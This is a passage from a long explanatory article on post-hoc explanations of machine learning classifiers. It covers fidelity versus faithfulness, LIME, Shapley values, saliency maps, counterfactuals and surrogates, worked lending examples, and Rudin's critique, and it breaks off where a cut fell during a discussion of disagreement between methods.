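# Post-hoc explanations of machine learning models, and whether explaining a model leaves it unchanged

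## What a post-hoc explanation is

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine learning model gave a particular output. It comes from a second algorithm, which had no part in producing that output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop such algorithms because lenders, hospitals and other institutions now rely on models whose workings nobody can follow directly, and the people affected want to know why they were refused a loan or why their scan looked suspicious.

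Most of these models are classifiers, which take a description of a case and attach a label, such as "cat" or "not cat" for a photograph, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. The items in the description are called features. They are pixel values for a photograph and might include income, debt and time in the current job for a loan application. A training procedure, rather than a person, produces the rule that leads from features to label. It runs the model on many labelled examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, whenever the model gets one wrong. In a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most recent progress in AI, the weights sit on the connections between layers of simple units, and a large network can have hundreds of billions of connections.

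A model can be a black box for different reasons. Its owner may keep the code as a trade secret, as the makers of some sentencing software do, and disclosure would fix that. The code may also be public but unintelligible to a loan applicant without technical training, in which case an expert could explain it. The problem is harder to fix when a model is too complex for even its developers to understand fully. They know how each unit computes and how training set the weights, but they still can't tell what a particular unit contributes to recognising a cat. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that one could always print every weight and activation in the network. The printout would be complete, but nobody could use it for a problem of real size.

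### A second model

A post-hoc explanation usually involves building a second model. The classifier being explained is the primary model. The explanation model is a simpler one, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features, used to explain the primary model's outputs. Typically, a program feeds inputs to the primary model, records its outputs and fits the explanation model to that record. The result is often a set of attributions, one number per feature for how much that feature contributed to the output.

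In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) call an explanation global if it covers all of a model's outcomes and local if it covers a specific one. A refused applicant wants a local explanation, while a regulator looking for discrimination probably wants a global one. Global explanations are harder to get because a simple model can often imitate a complex one near a single case but fail to imitate it across all cases.

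The alternative is to skip the second model and do the task itself with an inherently interpretable model, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules that people can follow step by step. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for doing this whenever the stakes are high. However, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that gives each word in the input a weight. Several researchers thought those weights directly showed what the network relied on, but later tests cast doubt on that.

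### From rule extraction to general-purpose tools

Explaining a computer's conclusion used to be fairly easy. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program for diagnosing blood infections, ran on hand-written rules, so it could list the ones that had led to a diagnosis. Neural networks have no such rules to list, so in the 1990s researchers tried to extract rules from networks after training. By the middle of the decade there were enough methods to warrant a review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995).

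One method from that period already has the whole structure of a modern post-hoc explanation. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that learns a decision tree by querying a trained network. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree grows, because each branch splits the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples that fit the current branch and using the network to label them. It needs no access to the network's internals, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it would work on other opaque systems.

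They tested it on four problems and capped each tree at 15 internal nodes. On heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the extracted tree 81.8%, while a tree that a standard program learned directly from the data was right 71.0% of the time. They also measured how often the tree and the network gave the same answer, right or wrong, and called this the tree's fidelity. It ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on congressional voting records.

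Larger funding came with *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which led to a four-year programme. DARPA attributed the problem to AI's success. Early symbolic systems left a readable trace of their inferences but were expensive and brittle, and the learned models that replaced them worked better but left no such trace. One strategy DARPA wanted to fund was "model induction", which meant experimenting on any model as a black box to infer an approximate, explainable one. It also suggested that story generation might help to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, a word that critics of the field later used as an accusation.

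DARPA's example of model induction was LIME, a tool from the same year that fits a simple linear model around a single input. A rival followed in 2017, based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Both work on almost any classifier, and both became widely used outside research. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) reports heavy use of Shapley values in industry and attributes it to their mathematical foundation and a convenient software library.

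### A lending model, and two ways to match it

Lending is a useful example of what can go wrong, partly because US law requires a creditor who refuses an applicant to state the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rule requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses Shapley values to pick the reasons given in refusal notices. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure.

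A much simpler lender might use a model that scores an applicant 1 if income is high and debt is low, and 0 otherwise, and approve those who score 1. We know the whole rule and can follow it without help, so we can check any proposed explanation against it. An outsider who sees only the scores might propose three explanation models.

| Income | Debt | Lender's model | "Approve if income is high" | "Refuse everyone" | "Approve if income is high or debt is low" |
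|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| high | high | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| low | low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| low | high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fidelity is how often the explanation model gives the same output as the primary model. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the income rule has a fidelity of 75%. The rule "refuse everyone" also has a fidelity of 75%, although it uses no factors. The "or" rule uses both of the right factors but has a fidelity of only 50%.

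Faithfulness, unlike fidelity, is whether the explanation names the factors that the primary model used. The income rule leaves out debt. In a town where everyone with a high income also had low debt, the second row of the table would be empty and the income rule would agree with the lender's model on every applicant, but it would still omit half of what the model checks. If a newcomer with a high income and large debts applied, the rule would predict approval and the model would reject them. The "or" rule names the right factors but combines them incorrectly. Sheh and Monteath distinguish "attribute identity" explanations, which cover which factors a model used, from "attribute use" explanations, which cover how it used them.

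Sheh and Monteath compare explanations to curves through data points, because infinitely many will fit any one decision, many will fit any finite set of decisions, and only one matches the process that produced them. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the habit of taking fidelity as evidence of faithfulness to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is hard to believe. Low fidelity is still a bad sign, because an explanation model that keeps giving the wrong output has missed something.

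Neither property depends much on how convincing an explanation sounds, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's prediction. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had no connection with the classifier's reasoning. User studies therefore can't determine whether an explanation is faithful, and neither can people's ratings, since anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

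Researchers use "faithfulness" and "fidelity" inconsistently. Rosenfeld and Richardson define faithfulness as similarity between the logic of the explanation and that of the model, and add that earlier authors called this fidelity. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), "fidelity" means reflecting the model's reasoning, which is faithfulness in their sense. In *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), it means approximating the model's predictions, though one of its measures is called "faithfulness correlation". In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues review 362 publications on evaluating explanations and criticise the field for also using related terms such as "interpretability" and "transparency" inconsistently. A report that a method is "highly faithful" may therefore mean only that it copies the model's outputs well, so the reader has to check how the term is defined.

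People who agree on the word can still disagree on the test. Shanklin and colleagues compare several tests, two of which are easy to run on the lending model. Suppose an applicant with high income and low debt gets a 1, and the proposed explanation is "income". The comprehensiveness test removes the factor in the explanation and looks for a drop in the score. Switching income to low drops the score from 1 to 0, so the explanation passes. The sufficiency test keeps that factor, removes everything else, and checks that the score holds. Keeping income high but switching debt to high also drops the score from 1 to 0, so the same explanation fails. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is wrong. "Income" can mean that the approval depended on income, which is true, or that income was enough for approval, which is false, and someone has to decide from the setting which meaning is intended.

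### Two directions of dependence

Two questions underlie these definitions: whether the explanation depends on what the primary model did (accuracy), and whether the primary model depends on the explanation (influence).

A natural way to check an explanation's accuracy is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes. For example, an applicant with low income and high debt might receive a notice that cites debt. If the lender then rewrites its model to use only income, the applicant still scores 0, but debt no longer affects the score. If the notice still cites debt, it never depended on how the model used debt. *Evaluating Explainability* describes a more general version of this check, which is to scramble the model's learned parameters and compare the explanations from before and after. If they look the same, they had little to do with what the model learned. Passing this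 check does not show that an explanation is accurate, because an algorithm that always cited whichever factor the model ignored would respond to every change in the model and be wrong each time.

To test whether an explanation influences the model, one can change or delete the explanation and see whether the model changes. Normally it does not, because the explanation algorithm only queries a finished model and sends nothing back. Madsen and colleagues list this as an advantage of post-hoc methods, which they say are "guaranteed" not to affect the model's performance. The guarantee holds for a fixed model and an explanation produced after the output. It does not cover cases where a developer retrains the model after reading the explanation, or the methods Sheh and Monteath mention in which the network learns to explain as part of its training.

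A requirement to explain decisions is sometimes meant to influence them. According to the legislative history that Shanklin and colleagues cite, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit was meant to reduce discrimination, on the theory that creditors who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This effect comes through the people who choose the model and doesn't depend on any particular notice being sent.

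An explanation's accuracy also doesn't determine whether it affects the model. A correct explanation that nobody reads has no effect on the lender's model. But a developer who believes the income rule may decide that the model neglects debt, when it already has a debt check, and add a second one with a stricter threshold. The incorrect explanation will then have caused some applicants who would have scored 1 to score 0.

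## How an explanation model is built

The lender's rule is short enough to read, but explanation methods have to work on models that nobody can read. They run the primary model on chosen inputs or, if the owner gives access to its internals, calculate how its output responds to tiny changes in each feature. Madsen and colleagues sort methods for language models by the access they need, from outputs alone to every weight in the network. Some methods produce attributions, some produce an altered input that would have received another label, and some produce a complete substitute for the primary model.

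### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one output at a time. Even a very irregular function can be roughly linear near a single point, so a weighted sum of a few features may describe it well there. LIME needs only the primary model's outputs to find that sum.

Suppose a network has labelled a photograph "Labrador". LIME first cuts the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, because a person can make sense of a patch but not of a single pixel value. It then represents the photograph as a list of ones, one for each patch. Changing a one to a zero means painting that patch grey. For a text, the ones and zeros record which words are present. The procedure then has five steps:

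1. Make thousands of altered copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the probability it gives to "Labrador".
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros. Errors on heavily weighted copies count for more, and the model may use only K patches (ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' photographs).
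5. Report the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the patch raised the probability of "Labrador", and a negative one means that it lowered it.

In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the case to explain, $f$ is the primary model and $g$ is a candidate explanation model from a family $G$ of simple models. Each $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ measures distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as $z$ gets less like $x$. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity and is infinite for any model with more than K features. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME picks K of them with lasso, a regression method that pushes small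 coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

This objective depends on the primary model only through its outputs. A good score therefore means high fidelity near $x$, although Ribeiro and colleagues also call it faithfulness. They separately tested faithfulness in the stricter sense on simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten features for any review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the features the classifiers used.

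LIME leaves out whatever a weighted sum of patches can't express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Sepia is a property of the whole image, so no selection of patches can explain the label. A linear model may also fit badly if the primary model is highly irregular even close to $x$. Users can detect this poor fit, because LIME can report how well its linear model matched the primary model on the altered copies.

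### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people spot one. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

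The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier had mislabeled two of them, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

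The sample is small, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. The case was also easy for LIME, since snow fills whole patches and the classifier relied on it heavily. Ribeiro and colleagues planted the link between wolves and snow in the training data, so they knew what a correct explanation would look like. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, a philosophical defence of post-hoc methods, wrongly describes the link as a coincidence.

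In another case from the same paper, an explanation pointed to a flaw that nobody had planted and that the usual accuracy test had missed. A classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, which have no such headers, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

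### Shapley values

A LIME user has to choose a distance measure and a width $\sigma$, and different choices give different coefficients. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wanted attributions that followed from stated principles instead. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, treating the features as players and the primary model's output as the payoff to divide among them.

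Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the output that one would expect knowing only the features in a subset $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. If the features are revealed one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in expected output when it is revealed, taken over all orders.

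The values have an additivity property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i$$

The base value $\phi_0$ is the expected output when no features are known, and the attributions add up to exactly the difference between it and the actual output. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to do this. Lundberg and Lee also require that a missing feature get an attribution of zero, and that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties.

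That theorem determines how to divide the credit once $v$ is fixed, but $v$ itself still has to be chosen. Most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so a program has to fill the gaps, for example with a fixed reference value or with values taken from other people in a dataset. The attributions depend on which it uses.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and 20 features already give more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the primary model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. They prove that one particular set of weights makes this regression return the Shapley values. LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, and those weights do not return the Shapley values.

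### One applicant, four pairs of numbers

For example, the lending model approves the applicant with high income and low debt. The income feature is 1 for high income and 0 for low, and the debt feature is 1 for low debt and 0 for high, so the lender's score is 1 only if both features are 1.

A linear model fitted to the four possible cases with equal weights has a coefficient of 1/2 for each feature and an intercept of −1/4. The coefficient for income is an average, since raising income from low to high adds 1 to the score when debt is low and nothing when debt is high. The fitted model gives the applicant 3/4 instead of 1, and it gives someone with neither feature −1/4, a score the lender never gives.

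LIME would give more weight to cases near the applicant. Suppose the weight is 1 for the applicant, 1/2 for each case that differs in one feature and 1/4 for the case that differs in both. Each coefficient rises to 2/3, and the intercept falls to −4/9. The average effect of income moves towards 1 because the two low-debt cases now have twice the total weight of the two high-debt cases. The fitted score becomes more accurate for the applicant, at 8/9, but less accurate for someone with neither feature, at −4/9. If the weights fall off faster, both coefficients approach 1.

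The Shapley calculation starts with someone who has neither feature and changes income and debt, one at a time, to match the applicant's. The score stays at 0 after the first change and rises to 1 after the second, so whichever feature changes second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature 0.5.

If we instead compare the same applicant with a population in which 80% of people have high income and, independently, 20% have low debt, the average score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Learning first that the applicant has high income raises the expected score by 0.04, to 0.2, and then learning that they have low debt raises it by 0.8, to 1. In the other order, low debt raises it by 0.64, to 0.8, and high income raises it by 0.2, to 1. Income therefore gets the average of 0.04 and 0.2, which is 0.12, and debt gets the average of 0.8 and 0.64, which is 0.72. These add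 up to 0.84, the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

| Method | Income | Debt | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much does each feature change the score, on average over all four cases? |
| Linear fit, nearby cases weighted more | 2/3 | 2/3 | How much does it change the score in cases like this one? |
| Shapley values against someone with neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | How should the two features share credit for the difference between these two people? |
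| Shapley values against the population | 0.12 | 0.72 | Why does this applicant score higher than average? |

All four pairs are correct, and the lender's rule is the same throughout. The rule treats income and debt identically, but in the last row debt gets six times as much credit as income because high income is common in that population and low debt is rare. The 0.72 therefore does not measure how much importance the lender attaches to debt.

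Correlated features raise another problem. Suppose that nobody in a town has both high income and high debt, and that the other three kinds of applicant are equally common. High income then guarantees low debt, so knowing that an applicant has high income is enough to predict a score of 1. If $v$ reflects this inference, income gets 7/12 and debt gets 1/12. If the program instead fills in debt at random from the town's population, ignoring the link with income, income gets 1/2 and debt gets 1/6. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the difference between a model's dependence on the information in a feature and its algebraic dependence on the feature. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values reflects the inference, but they suggest assuming that features are independent to make the calculation easier. Two programs that both report "SHAP values" can therefore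 give different values for the same applicant, even if neither has a bug.

### Global surrogates

A global surrogate imitates the primary model on all inputs. TREPAN, a tree-learning algorithm from the 1990s, builds surrogates of this kind. For the lending model, a tree that checks income and then debt makes the same decision every time. With real models, a tree small enough to read usually disagrees with the model on some inputs, and a reader can't tell which ones from the tree alone.

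*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) describes a surrogate for language models, a second model trained to give texts the same labels that the language model gave them. The surrogate splits a text into sentences and uses a neural text encoder to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. It compares these numbers with prototypes, which represent typical kinds of sentences from the training texts, and multiplies each similarity by a learned weight for that prototype. In the paper's example, a sentence about a spotless room in a hotel review has a similarity of 0.92 to the "cleanliness" prototype, whose weight is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the score for "positive". The explanation lists the sentences with their nearest prototypes and contributions.

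The surrogate gave the same label as the language model 89.6% of the time on average, across four datasets and four open-weight language models that are small by current standards (3 to 8 billion weights). It came close to its best performance with 128 training texts. Because it adds up each sentence's contribution separately, it can't represent how one sentence changes the meaning of another. Wei and colleagues chose an encoder so that the explanation could refer to whole sentences, which people find easier to follow than scores for single words, but a reader can't follow how the encoder turns a sentence into numbers.

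### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained image classifiers without making altered copies. They calculated the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for a class changes as each pixel changes slightly. The result is a linear approximation of the network around one image $I_0$:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b, \qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

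Like LIME, a saliency map uses a linear approximation of the model, but its slopes come from calculus instead of a regression on samples. One backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, gives the slope for every pixel. In the map, each pixel's brightness shows the size of its slope.

Taking the size of the gradient discards its sign, so the map doesn't distinguish pixels that would raise the score from those that would lower it. The map also describes only very small changes. If the lender's model used exact income and debt figures with a cut-off for each, a tiny change in either figure would affect almost no applicants. The gradient would then be zero for both features, although the model uses both. The method requires access to the network's internals.

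Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to find objects in photographs. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for that year's competition winner, which was trained on the objects' locations. That is a good result for a network trained only on labels. But maps score well on this test by highlighting the object, so a correct map of the wolf classifier would score badly because it would highlight the snow.

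*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that pixel-level maps also tend to be noisy, and then describes a later method, Grad-CAM. An image network's inner layers produce grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly the network responds to a learned pattern in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map in a late layer and averages it over the grid to get one weight per map. It then adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a rough heat map of the areas that counted towards the class. It leaves out fine detail and any evidence against the class.

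### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who wants to know what to do next may have little use for attributions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling her, for example, that she was refused a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have been approved if it had been £45,000. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of this requires describing the model's internal logic.

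To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the primary model fixed and changes the input until the output reaches a target $y'$, while staying as close to the original as it can:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the program increases $\lambda$ until the miss is small enough. The second term, $d$, is the distance between the original input and the altered one.

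The counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the entrance exam (the LSAT). They then looked for the changes that would give a student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual was an exam score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an impossible change in them added little to the distance. When the program scaled each feature by how much it typically varies and added up the absolute changes, the counterfactual for the same student and network kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

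A counterfactual leaves out every factor that it doesn't change. An applicant with high income and high debt would learn that the lender would have approved her with low debt, but not that her high income was also necessary. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about discrimination. If the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for some black students changed their race, while those for white students never did.

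### Networks that learn to explain

Kernel SHAP and the counterfactual search start from scratch for every new case. Training a network to produce explanations directly takes more computation at first, but little for each later explanation.

Jethani and colleagues did this for Shapley values. The obvious approach would be to calculate exact values for thousands of cases and train a network to reproduce them, but that would take far too long. FastSHAP instead picks a random case and a random subset of features $S$, and adjusts the network to reduce

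$$\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

The attributions for the features in $S$ should add up to the change those features make together. If the attributions also satisfy additivity, the best possible solution is the exact Shapley values, given enough data and a flexible enough network. On census, news and bankruptcy data, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of the model per case to match the accuracy FastSHAP reached in one pass. By default, FastSHAP also trains a third model to imitate the primary model on inputs with some features hidden, and uses it to calculate $v$. Any mistakes this third model makes in imitating the primary model carry over into the attributions.

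*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to mark the parts of a photograph that an image classifier relies on. For each class, the network outputs a mask that keeps some pixels and hides the rest. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the network trains. The training objective rewards masks that let the classifier recognise the object from the visible part but leave it unsure when given only the hidden part. Further terms keep the masks small and smooth. For photographs of trains, the mask also included the tracks, as did the maps from all the other methods compared. The likely reason is that most training photographs of trains show tracks. If so, the tracks are a cue like the snow, except that nobody planted them deliberately. In another photograph, the mask spread from a horse to the bars below it, while most of the other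 methods highlighted only the horse. Stalder and colleagues admit that the classifier might really have used the bars.

Once trained, their network explains a new photograph without running the classifier. This makes it fast, but the explanation can't reflect anything unusual the classifier does with that photograph. If the owner updates the classifier without retraining the explainer, the masks will stay the same and describe a model that is no longer in use.

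### What people use now

*XAI-Arena* (2026) lists LIME and SHAP among the common methods in practice, along with DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, and two global methods, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots show how predictions change as one feature varies, and permutation importance measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy.

The best usage figures come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms. Of those already using AI, 81% used some explanation method and 64% used SHAP. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that the most common methods were SHAP, in 17 papers, and Grad-CAM, in 7. Those are counts of research studies, so they may not match what hospitals do.

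For language models, the best evidence of which methods people use is a small set of interviews. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) asked 15 experts which methods they had used in their projects. Eight named SHAP, seven named LIME and six named gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. All of these methods score each word or word fragment. Wei and colleagues compared their surrogate with several of them, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

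The default settings give an idea of how much computation an explanation takes. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), LIME makes 5,000 altered copies for each explanation and reports the ten largest attributions. Kernel SHAP fills in missing features from 100 background cases, and Integrated Gradients takes 50 steps from an input of all zeros. The choice of background cases can change the attributions a great deal, as the lending example showed, but a user who accepts the defaults may never think about it.

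Regulators have started to mention these tools by name. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. The association advises that an insurer's use of a complex AI system could depend on also using a tool such as Shapley values or LIME. It adds that these tools have limitations, and that insurers could consider a simpler model where the limitations or the risks are serious.

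## Whether the explanation names the factors the classifier used

LIME, SHAP and the other common methods return an explanation for any input. The explanation usually looks sensible, but it may not name the factors the classifier used. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it often doesn't, and that courts, hospitals and lenders should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Researchers have tested the methods in several ways, and many of the results support her, although at least one set of bad scores came from a flaw in the test.

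### Rudin's five objections

Rudin argues that a model doesn't have to be complicated to reach top accuracy, at least for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of previous offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved the predictions significantly. She also notes that DARPA's call for proposals illustrated the commonly assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with a graph that had no data behind it.

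Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, found this list in records from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
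2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this rule list and COMPAS make both kinds of error at similar rates. That is a good reason not to buy a secret score, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it. So the rule list matched a secret model, but not necessarily a complex one. The grid project is more relevant to neural networks.

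Her next objection is that explanations are unfaithful. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If an explanation model matched the original model perfectly, the institution could discard the original and use the explanation. An explanation model that is still needed alongside the original must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing.

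This argument works against global surrogates, which are meant to imitate the whole primary model, but not against true statements that describe only part of a model. For example, "The lender's model uses income and debt and nothing else" can be entirely correct, even though nobody could approve loans using that statement alone.

Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. The maps show which pixels mattered but not what the network did with them. Researchers usually print only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label can look just as convincing.

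Black boxes also make it hard to add information from outside the database. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to add it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. With the rule list, a judge can see what is missing. A faithful list of COMPAS's factors would also show what is missing, but not how much weight the judge should give it.

Finally, an institution with an explanation model has two models to troubleshoot, and an odd result could come from either. Complicated models are also easier to use incorrectly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. But an explanation can also help to find faults, as it did with the wolves and huskies. Rudin acknowledges this when discussing a network for reading X-rays that had learned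 to rely on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one kind of machine. She says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

### High fidelity with the wrong factor

Rudin thinks a more important misconception is that an explanation model with high fidelity must use the same features as the original. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with a high income, refuses everyone else, and never receives postcodes. Half of the lender's 1,000 applicants have high incomes, and most of those live in the north of the town.

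| | North postcode | South postcode |
|---|---|---|
| High income (approved) | 450 | 50 |
| Low income (refused) | 50 | 450 |

An outsider who sees only postcodes and decisions might propose the rule "approve if the postcode is in the north". The rule matches the lender's decision in 900 of 1,000 cases, so its fidelity is 90%. But the lender doesn't use postcodes, and the rule omits the only factor the lender uses.

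Testing more applicants from the same town won't reveal the mistake. To find it, we have to break the link between postcode and income. If we assign the 1,000 postcodes at random, half north and half south, each cell of the table will hold about 250 people. The lender's decisions all stay the same, but the postcode rule now agrees with only about 500 of them, so its fidelity drops to about 50%, no better than chance.

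SHAP can make the same mistake if the program infers missing features from the known ones. For an applicant from the north with a high income, SHAP then gives 0.3 to income and 0.2 to postcode. If the program instead fills in income at random from the whole town, postcode gets 0, which is right for this lender.

Rudin thinks this is what went wrong in the best-known criticism of COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them after accounting for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But in the data Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race. If COMPAS uses age in a non-linear way, a linear model can't fully capture that, and race may help to predict the part it misses. Rudin says only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond these correlations. Because COMPAS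 is secret, outsiders can't settle the question by changing one factor and running the model again.

She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary can still matter. In the example, the lender refuses 90% of applicants from the south, and people there may reasonably object, whatever inputs the model uses.

### Methods that disagree

We usually don't know which factors a real model used, so researchers have looked for indirect signs that an explanation may be wrong, such as different methods explaining the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw numbers weren't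 comparable. They worried when methods disagreed about which features ranked highest, in what order, or whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. The results depended on the kind of data:

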